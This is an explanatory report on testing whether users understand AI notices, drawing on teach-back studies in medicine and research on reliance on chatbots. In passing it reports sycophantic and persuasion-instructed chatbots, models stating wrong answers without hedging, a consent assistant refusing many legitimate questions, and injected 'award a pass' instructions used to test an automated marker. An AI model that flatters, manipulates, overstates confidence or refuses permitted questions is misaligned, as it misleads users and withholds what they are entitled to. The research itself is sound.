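Even 200 answers give only a rough error rate. Suppose 80 of them came from people who didn't understand, and the model passed 12 of those, or 15%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 9% to 24%, which means about 35 to 98 of the 400 users wrongly passed. For a fact about medicine doses, the builders should collect more wrong answers before relying on the marker, and test it again whenever the model or guide changes.

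### Hazards and what to do about them

A chatbot that makes up its own follow-up questions can give the answer away. If it asks "So you'd check with the pharmacist first?", the user can just say yes, and the marker may accept that as an explanation. To guard against this, builders can limit the chatbot to questions they have tested, plus a neutral "Can you say more about that?" This makes the conversation stiffer. In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025), a small model trained on a strict dialogue structure couldn't adapt the way human educators did, although it came close to them on comprehension. Users may also try to get the answer from the chatbot. In the physics study, one pair of students asked whether their work was correct, got a question in return, and asked again.

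Praise for a vague answer is harder to notice, because it pleases everyone. The sycophantic chatbot that Bo and colleagues tested left students with more of their misconceptions, and most of the students didn't notice. If the pharmacy's assistant replies "Exactly right!" to "be careful", Marta will leave more confident but no better informed. The assistant should therefore confirm an answer only after the separate marker has returned "understood". Each week the builders can also mix in 100 vague answers, along with a few containing instructions to award a pass, and stop using the marker if it accepts more than a handful.

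A company that gains from each sign-up also has a reason to make its examiner persuasive. Bickmore and colleagues' participants rated their likelihood of signing at 6.2 out of 7 with the animated character and 2.8 with the human, though they understood about as much with each. Rumi's users trusted the researchers more than people who had read the form did, and Xiao and colleagues warn that personalizing such a chatbot could persuade people to take part. The company should give a random group the plain notice instead and compare the two groups. If more people agree after talking to the chatbot but they understand no more, the chatbot is persuading them without improving their understanding. An outside reviewer should approve the marking guide and re-mark a sample of answers.

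The assistant also needs limits on what it answers. In *RESPECT*, Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026) built a consent assistant that draws on approved documents and declines questions it shouldn't answer. It refused 97% of 100 misleading, inappropriate or off-topic test questions, but answered only 25 of 36 legitimate ones. GPT-4, given the whole consent document, refused 90% and answered all 36. Marta is protected when the assistant won't advise her on whether to agree, but refusing to tell her who can read her father's letter would protect the company instead. The builders should therefore list the questions the assistant must always answer and test those separately.

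Finally, the exchange creates personal data before the user has agreed to anything. About a fifth of the questions people asked Rumi were small talk, and one participant mentioned sleeping badly. A teach-back transcript can also reveal that someone reads poorly or is easily misled, which would help anyone who wants to mislead them. Asking about invented people reduces what users disclose. The company should delete the text once it has the label, never train on it, and keep only the record. The outside reviewer would then have no real users' answers to re-mark, so the sample should come from paid testers who have agreed to it. Users who dispute a label should be able to save their answers before the company deletes them.

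## Where health care's checks failed

The pharmacy's assistant will ask every user its question because the builders made it a fixed step, but doctors who believe in teach-back often leave it out. Feinberg, Ogrodnick and colleagues (2019), in *Perception Versus Reality*, recorded 16 residents (doctors in training after medical school) at two clinics near Atlanta. The residents rated the importance of teach-back at 8.3 out of 10, and 60% said they used it in many of their visits, but the recordings contained two uses in 80 visits (2.5%).

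The questionnaire let residents say only that they used teach-back in "never", "some", "many" or "all" visits. The study's 60% figure therefore seems to be the share of residents who chose "many", although summaries usually present it as how often residents believed they used teach-back. On either reading, residents reported using it far more often than they did in the recorded visits. They also knew they were being recorded, so they may have used it even less in everyday practice.

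Researchers who ask people to join studies have the same blind spot. Of the 115 staff whom O’Sullivan and colleagues surveyed, 88% said they checked understanding. Most of these asked people if they had understood, and only 35 (30% of all the staff) used teach-back. The survey report contrasts these answers with an analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions, where doctors did not confirm understanding in nearly 83% of cases. Only five cancer doctors led those discussions, so the 83% may reflect their habits more than the profession's.

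A software company is unlikely to forget the question, but it can easily miss some users even if its policy is to check everyone. The phone app might include the check while the website doesn't. An engineer might switch it off for a tenth of new users as an experiment and never switch it back on. In an office, one colleague might set up 40 accounts and answer for everybody.

To catch this, the builders can divide the number of accounts with a recorded first answer by the number of new accounts, separately for each app, language and sign-up method. Someone from another team should also open a few accounts by each method every month. Outside reviewers may miss the problem if they read only the notice. *Informed consent in randomised controlled trials* describes the same weakness in medicine, where ethics committees scrutinize the leaflet but pay less attention to what recruiters say or what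 patients understand. It develops a way to rate the consent discussions.

### Understanding that faded within days

When staff do carry out the check, patients may soon forget what they explained. Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, studied 483 adults leaving a Dutch emergency department with a new medical problem. The first 239 had the usual conversation with a doctor. The hospital then spent a week teaching its nurses the teach-back method, and the next 244 patients went through it with a nurse after the doctor left. A researcher asked everyone about four topics immediately and again by phone two to four days later.

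| Patients who did not fully understand | Usual discharge | Teach-back | Usual discharge, 2–4 days later | Teach-back, 2–4 days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis | 18.8% | 2.5% | 19.1% | 8.3% |
| The treatment | 21.8% | 4.1% | 25.8% | 9.2% |
| Follow-up appointments | 13.4% | 3.8% | 12.1% | 6.1% |
| Which symptoms should bring them back | 41.3% | 8.1% | 51.4% | 30.1% |
| At least one of the four | 49.0% | 11.9% | 53.1% | 34.1% |

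The gap between the groups on the bottom row shrank from 37 points to 19 in less than a week. If the hospital had published only its discharge figures, it could have reported that 88% of patients understood everything after teach-back, but that figure had fallen to 66% by the time of the phone call.

The later figures are also fairer. The researcher's first questions covered the same four topics that the nurse had gone through minutes earlier, so the teach-back patients had already rehearsed the answers. They had also heard some of the information twice, from two people.

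Because the two groups came one after the other, anything else that changed at the hospital between summer and winter would look like an effect of teach-back. For example, 68% of the first group left during the busiest hours, compared with 44% of the second. The difference in results remained after adjusting for this and for education, age and the complexity of the problem, but without random assignment, the comparison can't rule out other causes.

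Patients most often forgot which symptoms meant they should come back. Like most facts in an AI notice, these are warnings about something that hasn't happened yet. Marta could correctly explain on Monday that an AI's answer can sound certain and be wrong, but not think of it three weeks later when she asks about her father's tablets late at night.

Other studies also found that knowledge fades. Seely and colleagues describe one in which heart-failure patients knew more immediately after teach-back, but the advantage shrank over time. *Ensuring fidelity*, an account of a remote diabetes program for Hispanic patients, reports that some could teach the information back right away but did not remember it at later visits, so the staff learned to repeat the main topics. Knowledge also fades after explanations that include no check. According to *A systematic review and narrative synthesis of health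 literacy interventions*, a Spanish-language photo story about depression raised knowledge of treatment by 0.91 standard deviations, but the gain had fallen to 0.53 a month later.

Habits seem to last better. Rosa and colleagues list studies in which heart patients took better care of themselves a week, a month or three months after teach-back, though most of these studies did not assign patients at random. In one of the children's trials that Şenol and colleagues reviewed, 30% of caregivers made a dosing error at home after an education package that combined teach-back with picture-based instructions, compared with 54% after standard counseling. One plausible explanation is that people remember what they do every day, or can look up, better than a warning they have not yet needed, but these studies did not test it.

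Many researchers stop measuring too soon to learn whether patients remember what they were taught. *The effect of multimedia education on patients’ health knowledge* reviewed 15 studies, only five of which retested people after two weeks or more.

A chatbot's builders can retest a random sample of users who passed, a week later and a month later, with one new scenario per person. They should count the people who don't reply, since those who reply are probably the keener users. If users forget a fact, the builders can repeat it at the moment it matters, such as when someone asks about a dose.

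The Dutch study had a second gap that retesting would not reveal. Doctors discussed warning symptoms with only 63% of patients, partly because nurses sometimes discussed the symptoms while putting on a cast. The researchers did not ask patients about topics that nobody had raised, so the table leaves those patients out. Similarly, a quiz drawn from a notice can't show that the notice left out something important. This is another reason to start from users' decisions when choosing the facts.

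### Gains on some facts and not others

Griffey, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of teach-back on comprehension of discharge instructions and satisfaction*, randomly assigned emergency patients with limited health literacy to teach-back or standard discharge instructions, then interviewed them and compared their answers with the medical record. Patients in the teach-back group better understood their medication, how to look after themselves and when to go for follow-up, but had no better understanding of their diagnosis or what had happened in the emergency department.

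They also did not feel that they understood more, although they did understand more on some topics. A company that judged its check by asking users how well informed they felt would have concluded that the check was useless.

The topics that improved were all things the patients had to do, possibly because someone can repeat "two tablets a day" without knowing what the tablets are for but must understand a diagnosis to explain it. This explanation does not fit every study. The Dutch patients improved on all four topics, including the diagnosis. Mahajan and colleagues also cite an American study that found the largest gain on the diagnosis and no significant gain on medication. They suspect the results differ partly because their own patients all had new problems, and so had more to learn.

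For the pharmacy's assistant, a partial gain would mean that Marta learns to ring the pharmacist about doses but not that any of the assistant's answers can be wrong. She would then correctly answer a test question about ibuprofen but still believe whatever the assistant said about her father's blood test. The builders can detect this by asking users about a situation that the explanation didn't mention. If users know only the rule about doses, the builders can write a separate instruction for each of the other serious situations or stop the assistant from answering questions about them.

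### An extra step that added little

Şenol and colleagues single out a toothpaste trial as the most direct test of teach-back. Researchers weighed the toothpaste that 85 caregivers put on a brush before and after the teaching. A visual aid brought the caregivers closer to the right amount. Half of them also received teach-back, which made no statistically significant further difference.

The toothpaste trial is weaker evidence against teach-back than it seems. By the earlier sample-size formula, a trial with about 42 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the SMD is at least 0.6. The large trial in veterans' hospitals found an SMD of 0.18. The toothpaste trial could easily have missed a gain of that size, so it mainly shows that adding teach-back to a good picture did not bring a large benefit.

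A second dental trial compared teach-back with standard advice for 78 preschool children and their caregivers. After a week, the teach-back children had fewer teeth with visible plaque only if their caregivers had a particular psychological profile. Dividing a small trial into subgroups often turns up one that seems to benefit, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

An AI company could also find, after a year of asking every new user a question, that the question taught them nothing. To avoid this, it can randomly assign some users to see only an explanation and others to see the explanation, answer the question and get a correction. A week later, everyone answers the same new scenario. Detecting a standardized mean difference of 0.18 takes about 500 people per group, which would be a lot for a hospital, but a popular chatbot might sign up that many in a morning.

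If the two groups tie, the question may still be worth keeping. Even if it teaches users nothing, it can identify those who have a fact wrong, so the company can change a setting for them. But if the company does nothing with the answers, it should drop the question.

### The people the studies left out

The people most likely to misunderstand are often missing from the evidence. Only four of 52 consent trials checked whether effects differed by health literacy. The Dutch study excluded patients who did not speak enough Dutch, and some eligible patients declined to take part. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that some of those who declined may have felt they were being tested or feared making mistakes, and that those who declined would probably have scored lower. All the patients in Feinberg and colleagues' study spoke English as their first language, and 96% had finished high school.

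Some people are never offered a place in a study, so nobody checks their understanding. O'Sullivan and colleagues asked research staff what made them less likely to offer someone a place, and 28% said it was a belief that the person would not understand the study. Staff may mean this kindly, but it raises the average understanding of those who join and denies the others the chance to hear an explanation.

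Doctors may also use the check more often with some groups than others. In the 158 visits Feinberg and colleagues studied, residents used teach-back with 37% of men and 21% of women, but about equally at every level of health literacy. The study included so few doctors that the difference between men and women could be due to chance, but the overall rate alone would not have shown it.

Two studies show that the omissions can be avoided. Griffey and colleagues recruited only patients with limited health literacy, so their gains apply to the people who most need help. The diabetes program taught patients in their preferred language, one topic at a time. The review of work with Spanish speakers also includes films and videos made for them, but the studies of these mostly test whether a better explanation works, not whether a check does.

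For a chatbot, the most likely gap is language, because many people use chatbots in languages in which the company never tested its notice. Even a correct translation of the quiz can test understanding poorly, because the wrong options came from interviews with English speakers and may not match what other users believe. The builders should interview speakers of each language and set the same targets for every language. For each language, they should also measure how often the automated marker wrongly passes or fails users and how many people leave at the question. Until they do, any claim about how many users understand should name the languages tested.

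### Embarrassment, hurry and help with the answer

Patients can feel insulted when staff ask them to repeat what they were told. *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* covers seven papers on teach-back and concludes that patients understood and remembered more but were less satisfied. Patients in one study called it "condescending". Griffey and colleagues found no change in satisfaction, so the effect may depend on how staff ask. Before training, the residents near Atlanta tended to quiz patients on what they had just been told. Afterwards, the residents were more likely to say they had covered a lot and wanted to be sure the patient understood.

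Seely and colleagues recommend opening the check with a sentence such as "I want to make sure I explained correctly." An app can say "Help us check that this notice is clear", as long as that's true. If a wrong answer will keep the user out, the app should say so.

Time is the reason staff give most readily. Among the research staff, 40% named time pressure as a difficulty in consent discussions. The Dutch teach-backs added an average of 1 minute 39 seconds to a conversation of 3 minutes 11 seconds, lengthening it by about half. Feinberg and colleagues, however, found that visits with teach-back were not significantly longer than visits without it. In a software company, the pressure comes from whoever watches the sign-up figures, and they will want to cut the slowest question first. That question is easier to defend if the builders agree in advance how many seconds the whole check may take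 and which facts they would give up last.

Clinicians can also unintentionally lead patients to the right answer. One resident, checking what a patient knew about a headache medicine, began to ask "how many pills are you not supposed to", which reveals that there is a limit. In the visits after the training, all but two of the patients who did a teach-back answered correctly, and those two said only that everything was good. By comparison, nearly half of the Dutch patients had failed to fully understand at least one thing after an ordinary discharge.

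The residents may have explained things more clearly because they knew they would be asking questions. But easy questions and helpful prompts would produce the same result, so a company should be suspicious if nearly everyone passes its check the first time. It can ask a sample of those users a new question about the same fact, without hints. If 97% passed the check but only 70% answer the new question correctly, the check probably gave away the answer.

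### How much better delivery would fix

Defenders of teach-back can reply that most of these failures came from not doing it properly, and a large literature supports the method. In *Teach-back: A systematic review of implementation and impacts* (2020), Talevski and colleagues found that 95% of the studies they reviewed reported a benefit. They recommend that clinicians use the method, and suggest showing staff the good results so that they keep using it.

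The reply is strongest on checks that nobody carries out. After one hour of training, with videos, sample phrases and discussion of the first recordings, the residents near Atlanta used teach-back in 41 of 78 visits (53%). Ten of them used it in more than four-fifths of their visits, while the other six never did. So a short course can change what many doctors do, at least for the three months the study covered and with a recorder in the room. But a manager who saw only the average would not know that six residents needed a different kind of help.

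Poor delivery is a much weaker explanation for why gains fade. The Dutch researchers timed all 244 teach-backs, so the nurses did them, and half the advantage still disappeared within four days. Some of the teach-backs may have been poor, since the shortest lasted 21 seconds. But the average was long enough to go over the main points, and patients had nearly all of those points right when they left. Staff in Griffey and colleagues' trial also had little chance to forget the method, yet it helped with instructions but not with the diagnosis.

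The 95% figure is also inconclusive. It counts studies that reported a benefit, however small. Most of those studies compared teach-back with general education, and most measured learning immediately afterwards, when the Dutch study also found its largest gain.

Few researchers have tested the defenders' reply by recording what staff did and checking whether patients gained more when staff followed every step. Without such tests, supporters can credit teach-back for any good result and still blame staff for any disappointing one. Şenol and colleagues ask future trials to define the steps and check that staff follow them, and Seely and colleagues point out that the method has no standard definition.

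Software makes that test much easier. The chatbot's logs record whether each user got the explanation, the question, the correction and the second question, and how long each took. If users who went through every step have still forgotten the fact a week later, better delivery on the first day won't help, and the builders should move the reminder to just before the user acts.

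## Finding out whether understanding changes how people use AI

A user can remember every fact a week later and still not act on any of them. Marta could pass the pharmacy's quiz, then follow the assistant's next answer about a dose without checking it, because it is late and the answer looks sensible. To catch this, the builders have to watch what people do with the assistant's answers. Medical researchers had the same problem with parents who could recite a dose, so they had the parents measure it out.

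### Doses in a syringe

In 2008, Yin and colleagues published a trial from the emergency department of a US public hospital that treated many low-income families. Consultant360's *Simple Interventions Can Reduce Medication Errors* describes the method. The researchers randomly assigned 245 parents who were taking home liquid medicine for a child to receive either ordinary spoken instructions or a package that took up to three minutes. The package combined picture-based instructions, a medication log, a demonstration with a measuring device and teach-back. Researchers later watched parents measure a dose. Şenol and colleagues report that among parents giving a daily medicine, 5.4% of the package group measured a dose that was more than 20% off, compared with 47.8% of the others. For medicines given only when needed, the figures were 15.6% and 40.0%.

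Carroll, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Health Literacy–Informed Communication to Reduce Discharge Medication Errors in Hospitalized Children*, tested a similar five-minute package on 198 caregivers. Two days after the child went home, an app prompted the caregiver to draw up a dose and photograph the syringe. Two staff members who didn't know which group the caregiver was in read the dose from the photograph. Far fewer caregivers made a dosing error with the package.

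Both teams also asked parents to state the dose. The Yin figures below come from a 2007 conference abstract, *Use of a Low Literacy Pictogram-based Intervention to Reduce Medication Errors*, and differ slightly from the published ones.

| Group | Could state the dose | Measured it accurately |
|---|---|---|
| Yin, daily medicine, ordinary instructions | 73.6% | 50.0% |
| Yin, daily medicine, package | 100% | 94.6% |
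| Carroll, ordinary instructions | 79.7% | 45.8% |
| Carroll, package | 93.4% | 69.6% |

In Carroll's ordinary-instructions group, about 80% of parents knew the dose but 54% mismeasured it, so at least a third must have known the dose and still measured it wrong. A quiz would have made these parents look safer than they were and understated the benefit of the package, which raised knowledge by 14 points and measuring accuracy by 24. A picture of a correctly filled syringe can help a parent who couldn't state the dose from memory.

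Carroll counted any departure from the prescribed dose as an error, and most of the errors were small. Only 2.5% of the package group and 12.5% of the others were off by more than 10%. About a quarter of the caregivers never sent a photograph, and the package group happened to have better health literacy. Adjusting for such differences cut the gap in average error from 2.3 percentage points to 1.5. Şenol and colleagues still rate the evidence on dosing accuracy as moderately certain, the highest rating they give any outcome in children's care.

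### Forty answers, ten of them wrong

One way to test how people use a chatbot is to give them tasks in which some of its answers are wrong. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is right and rejecting or checking it when it is wrong.

The builders might collect 40 of the chatbot's answers to everyday questions, 30 right and 10 wrong. The wrong ones should be mistakes the chatbot actually made, in its usual confident tone. For each answer, participants say whether they would act on it as written. They can open links and search the web, because otherwise the test would mostly measure what they already knew. The builders don't tell them how many answers are wrong until the end, when they should also tell them which ones.

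| User | Right answers accepted (of 30) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Sound decisions (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts everything | 30 | 10 | 30 (75%) |
| Distrusts everything | 0 | 0 | 10 (25%) |
| Discriminates | 27 | 2 | 35 (88%) |
| Trusts everything a bit less | 18 | 6 | 22 (55%) |

The user in the bottom row might once have trusted everything and then read a stern warning. They now accept four fewer wrong answers, but they also reject 12 right ones. They are no better at telling the two apart, since they accept 60% of each, yet a survey would show a drop in trust that looks healthy. The figure to watch is the gap between the two acceptance rates, which is 70 points for the user who discriminates (90% minus 20%) and zero for the other three.

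Whether more caution helps anyway depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose an unnecessary call to the pharmacist counts as 1 unit of harm and acting on a wrong answer about a dose counts as 10. The total harm is then 100 for the user who trusts everything, 72 for one who trusts everything a bit less, 30 for one who distrusts everything and 23 for one who discriminates between right and wrong answers. For doses, Marta's pharmacy could reasonably settle for customers who always ring. But people would have little reason to use a recipe chatbot that taught them to check everything. A trust score is the same in both cases, so it can't show which outcome a company has achieved.

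The total of sound decisions can also mislead. If only one answer in 40 were wrong, the user who trusts everything would score 39, while the one who tries to tell right answers from wrong ones would score about 36. The builders should always report the two acceptance rates separately. Because the test is short, its results are better for comparing groups than for judging individuals. Someone who accepts 2 of 10 wrong answers could have a true rate anywhere from 6% to 51%.

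Rejecting correct AI suggestions is a mistake, and expertise doesn't prevent it. *AI Knows Best* (2025) compared tutors with online crowd workers on tutoring decisions. In three of the conditions with AI suggestions, the tutors were more likely to make the wrong decision when the AI was right.

Acceptance rates don't show why someone rejected an answer. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) separate three steps: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and letting the result affect the decision. Nearly all of the 18 studies they compared looked at the last step, but only six looked at checking and two at suspicion. Software can record checking directly. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave each participant eight tasks, half with wrong answers, and logged clicks on sources, time spent and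 follow-up questions. According to Blanchard and colleagues, sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, while explanations made them more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers.

The builders have to assign the explanation at random to find out whether understanding made the difference. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot's answer was wrong, people with more chatbot literacy were more likely to reach the right answer, and people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to. But people who know a lot about chatbots may also be more careful, which could explain why they did better.

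### What warnings change

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* reports a randomized trial of the warning most users know, the line under the text box. In the trial, 186 fourth-year medical students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then saw ChatGPT's argument for the diagnosis they had not chosen, with or without the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". The warning did not significantly change how much they followed ChatGPT's advice. Because either diagnosis was defensible, the trial can't show whether the warning helps people spot errors.

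Blanchard and colleagues conclude that such general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. In one study, they helped people spot errors and rely on the system appropriately in three kinds of task. The pharmacy therefore has a reason to name the mistakes its assistant makes, such as confusing two strengths of the same tablet.

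In the largest test, reminding people that they were talking to a machine had no detectable effect on their opinion of the chatbot or on its influence over them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. One group saw a banner above the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human". A second group's banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third group's gave the same warning and added that such agreement harms relationships. A fourth group saw no banner.

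The two stronger banners lowered trust and perceived objectivity, by standardized mean differences of 0.11 to 0.18. They did not reliably make people less sure that they were in the right (0.08 and 0.09) or more willing to make amends (0.06 and −0.01), so a company that measured only trust would have reported a success without finding this out. The uncertainty ranges for the results on being in the right extend to about 0.20, above the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth finding, so the banners may have had a small effect that the experiment missed.

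A warning did reduce political persuasion by a chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans used a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read that chatbots can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side. Their opinions moved 48% less than those of people who saw no warning (95% range 37% to 59%). The difference was about two points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbot didn't move people far to begin with. General trust in AI did not fall significantly.

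This is the best result for any warning here, but it covers only half of the 40-answer test. Every chatbot in the experiments was trying to persuade, so the results can't show whether warned people would also discount a chatbot that gave a fair summary. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may be harder to resist because it concerns people's view of themselves and may work through the feeling of being understood, which their banners didn't change.

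Some warnings may backfire. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that users take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. The evidence is self-reports from 52 people, so this is still only a hypothesis.

### Hedged answers

A chatbot could instead say when it is unsure about a particular answer. This helps only if the answers it hedges are the ones more likely to be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models did not hedge 75.3% of their wrong answers. On the study's questions, hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. So a hedge is a useful warning, but Marta would be badly wrong to assume that an answer without one is correct.

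Misplaced hedges can make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI partner hedged whenever its own estimate indicated uncertainty. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% for wrong answers it hedged, and from 87% to 49% for right answers it hedged by mistake. The gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers shrank from 30 points to 8. The differences between the hedged and plain versions were not statistically significant, so the result is tentative. When the researchers had the AI hedge only wrong answers, acceptance of right answers barely changed.

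Urging people to be skeptical has the same weakness. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau ran two experiments in which people classified images with AI advice that got worse over time. Calls for distrust did not improve people's performance and tended to harm it, according to a summary by TRR 318, a research center based at Paderborn University.

### Short courses in AI literacy

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) comes closest to the 40-answer test. High school seniors solved math puzzles with advice from ChatGPT that was wrong half the time. Some had first read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. Students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and the text did not significantly reduce this. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the trial, students who had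 read the text ignored more of the correct advice. Counting only rejected advice might have made this look like progress.

People with longer training can also be misled by AI errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI literacy training, worked through six invented cases. Both groups could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which were sound for one group and contained serious planted errors for the other. The group given the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

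Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a two-hour workshop with 116 middle school students. Those who took it handled a language model better during a science task, while the others struggled to write useful prompts and challenge poor answers. The study measured only short-term effects, and its sample was too small to show which part of the workshop mattered. Still, a consent screen that has users open a misleading link and find the mistake would be easy to try.

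Most courses are never tested this way. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (*Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, 2026) point out that the case for AI literacy training for teachers rests largely on self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. They instead tracked what 87 college educators did with their training, using the 214 chatbots that came out of it and more than 17,000 messages over a year and a half. Higher scores on a literacy scale may not come with gains even in related skills. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who took the training scored higher overall (55.2 against 51.4) but rated themselves no better at recognizing AI persuasion.

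### Two weeks with a second opinion

Laboratory tasks make people unusually attentive, so the builders also need evidence from ordinary use. In *SAFETY NUDGES*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension in which a second AI model checked each answer for problems such as overconfidence or claims that were probably made up. When the model found a problem, the extension highlighted the passage and showed a small flag below the answer. The extension hid its flags during the first week and showed them during the second.

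At the end, 44 of the 45 participants said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. Their logged behavior changed much less. People asked for a source, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot 8.7% of the time after a hidden flag and 10.8% after a visible one, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.32). Challenges and corrections rose from 2.4% to 6.2%, but requests for sources fell.

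During the week with flags, people also reported doing less of all five checking habits in the survey, though only the drop in seeking other viewpoints was statistically significant. Some treated the extension as a safety net, and one felt more comfortable trusting answers it had not flagged. Any warning that appears on only some answers risks making people trust the rest more. The extension flagged 44% of answers, and people said a third of the flags they rated were unhelpful, so they had reason to ignore some of them.

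The study had no separate comparison group, and participants earned money for rating flags, so it can't show whether flags work. But it does show how much awareness and behavior can differ in the same people over the same two weeks. People have only a partial sense of their own habits. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), the correlation between how much students thought they over-relied on AI and how much they actually did was 0.355.

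### Why user ratings are a poor substitute

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) gives good reason to think that the user ratings companies already collect don't show whether people are relying on a chatbot sensibly. The study tested one language model with no special instructions, with instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and with mild or strong instructions to flatter. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to prioritize accuracy ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the standard version and 8.7% for the version told to flatter strongly.

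Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and 198 others got feedback from one on emails they had written. In the discussions, people rated the accurate version lowest for respect and satisfaction. Its average for respect was 3.66 on a five-point scale, against 4.47 for the most flattering version. They also trusted it less than the standard version (3.73 against 4.26). Yet the versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions (about 37% of discussions) or in the quality of the finished emails.

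The researchers measured accuracy in separate tests, so raters did not knowingly choose wrong answers. People may have rated the accurate version lower because of its tone. A company that judged its chatbot by ratings would still have replaced the most accurate version with a less accurate one. Students in Bo and colleagues' study also rated two chatbots alike, although they relied on more of the flattering one's bad advice and did worse on the task with it.

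### Settings and what people paste in

For facts about data, counting how many users switch off training after reading the notice has the same flaw as measuring a drop in trust. In an invented example, training is on by default for 1,000 users. A week after they read the notice, the company asks what they want, and 600 object to training while 400 are happy to contribute.

| Notice | Objectors who switched training off (of 600) | Willing contributors who switched it off (of 400) | All who switched it off | Users whose setting matches their wishes |
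|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90 | 20 | 110 | 470 |
| Alarming | 420 | 280 | 700 | 540 |
| Clear | 360 | 20 | 380 | 740 |

The alarming notice has the highest opt-out rate, but the clear one leaves far more people with the setting they want. The alarming notice protects 60 more of the people who object to training, though turning training off by default would protect all 600.

What people type is harder to measure, because reading their chats would invade the privacy that the notice is about. The builders can instead give testers an invented hospital letter and ask them to find out from the chatbot whether the patient can take ibuprofen. Suppose the letter contains four details that affect the answer, such as the patient's age and kidney disease, and six that don't, such as the name and address. The builders want people to remove the six and keep the four. Someone who pastes in the whole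 letter resembles the user who trusts everything. Someone who also removes the kidney disease protects the patient's privacy but could get a dangerous answer. For real users, the builders can count deletions and changes to settings without reading any chats.

The evidence mostly shows that concern alone doesn't change what people do. Many of the ChatGPT users whom Tran and colleagues surveyed called their chats sensitive but still discussed their health. People are confused about training opt-outs and few use them, which fits the idea that understanding would change behavior but doesn't test it. Ben-Shahar and Chilton found that simpler privacy notices barely changed what people were willing to share, but the notices hardly improved understanding either, so the result doesn't show what people would do if they understood.

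In the safety-nudges study, only six of the 45 participants said the flags had made privacy risks more visible. Participants rated 18 flags about private information and found 8 of them helpful. Their average concern about privacy fell from 3.22 to 2.71 out of 5, but the drop was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The study did not report whether they typed in less private information.

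### Which claims a comprehension check can support

A comprehension check can support a claim about what people know. Claims about what they do need other evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Most users know that a linked source may not support the answer | A comprehension check on a sample of users |
| Users are able to check a source | Show-back, in which they check one |
| The notice helps users reject wrong answers | A randomized test with right and wrong answers, reporting both acceptance rates |
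| Users check answers in daily life | Logs or observation over several weeks of ordinary use |
| Users chose their training setting knowingly | A comprehension check, plus a comparison of settings with wishes |

We can infer more about behavior from a low score than from a high one. If 60% of users think a link proves an answer, many of them will probably not open it because they see no reason to, though some will out of habit. But if 90% know that the linked page may not support the answer, they could all still leave it unopened because they are in a hurry.

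Running a 40-answer test for every change of wording would be expensive. The builders could run it once for the facts that can do the most harm if misunderstood, assigning the notice at random. If the notice that raises quiz scores also widens the gap between how often users accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, the quiz is a reasonable substitute for the test when the builders make small edits later. If scores rise but the gap doesn't change, the company can say that users know more, but not that they are safer.

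## What the law accepts as proof, and how to judge a claim that users understand

Few of the rules on an AI company's notices require it to run any of these tests. Some require a notice, some require an act of agreement such as a click, and a few require evidence that people understood. The table sorts the main rules as they stand in early December 2026.

| Rule | Notice | Act of agreement | Evidence of understanding |
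|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, where a company relies on consent | Yes, in clear language | Yes, and the company must be able to prove it | No |
| EU AI Act, chatbots (Article 50) | Yes, that the user is dealing with an AI | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (Article 13), from December 2027 | Yes, as instructions for the organization using the system | No | The instructions must be comprehensible, but the article sets no test |
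| EU AI Act, AI literacy (Article 4) | No, but companies must support their staff's learning | No | No |
| US contract law, click-through terms | Yes, that terms exist | Yes | No |
| UK Consumer Duty, financial firms | Yes | No | Yes, from testing communications where appropriate |
| US guidance on AI-enabled medical devices | Yes, as labeling | No | Recommended, from tests on a sample of users |

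None of these rules makes a company check each user. The test that UK crypto firms must give is a rare exception.

### Proof of consent in Europe

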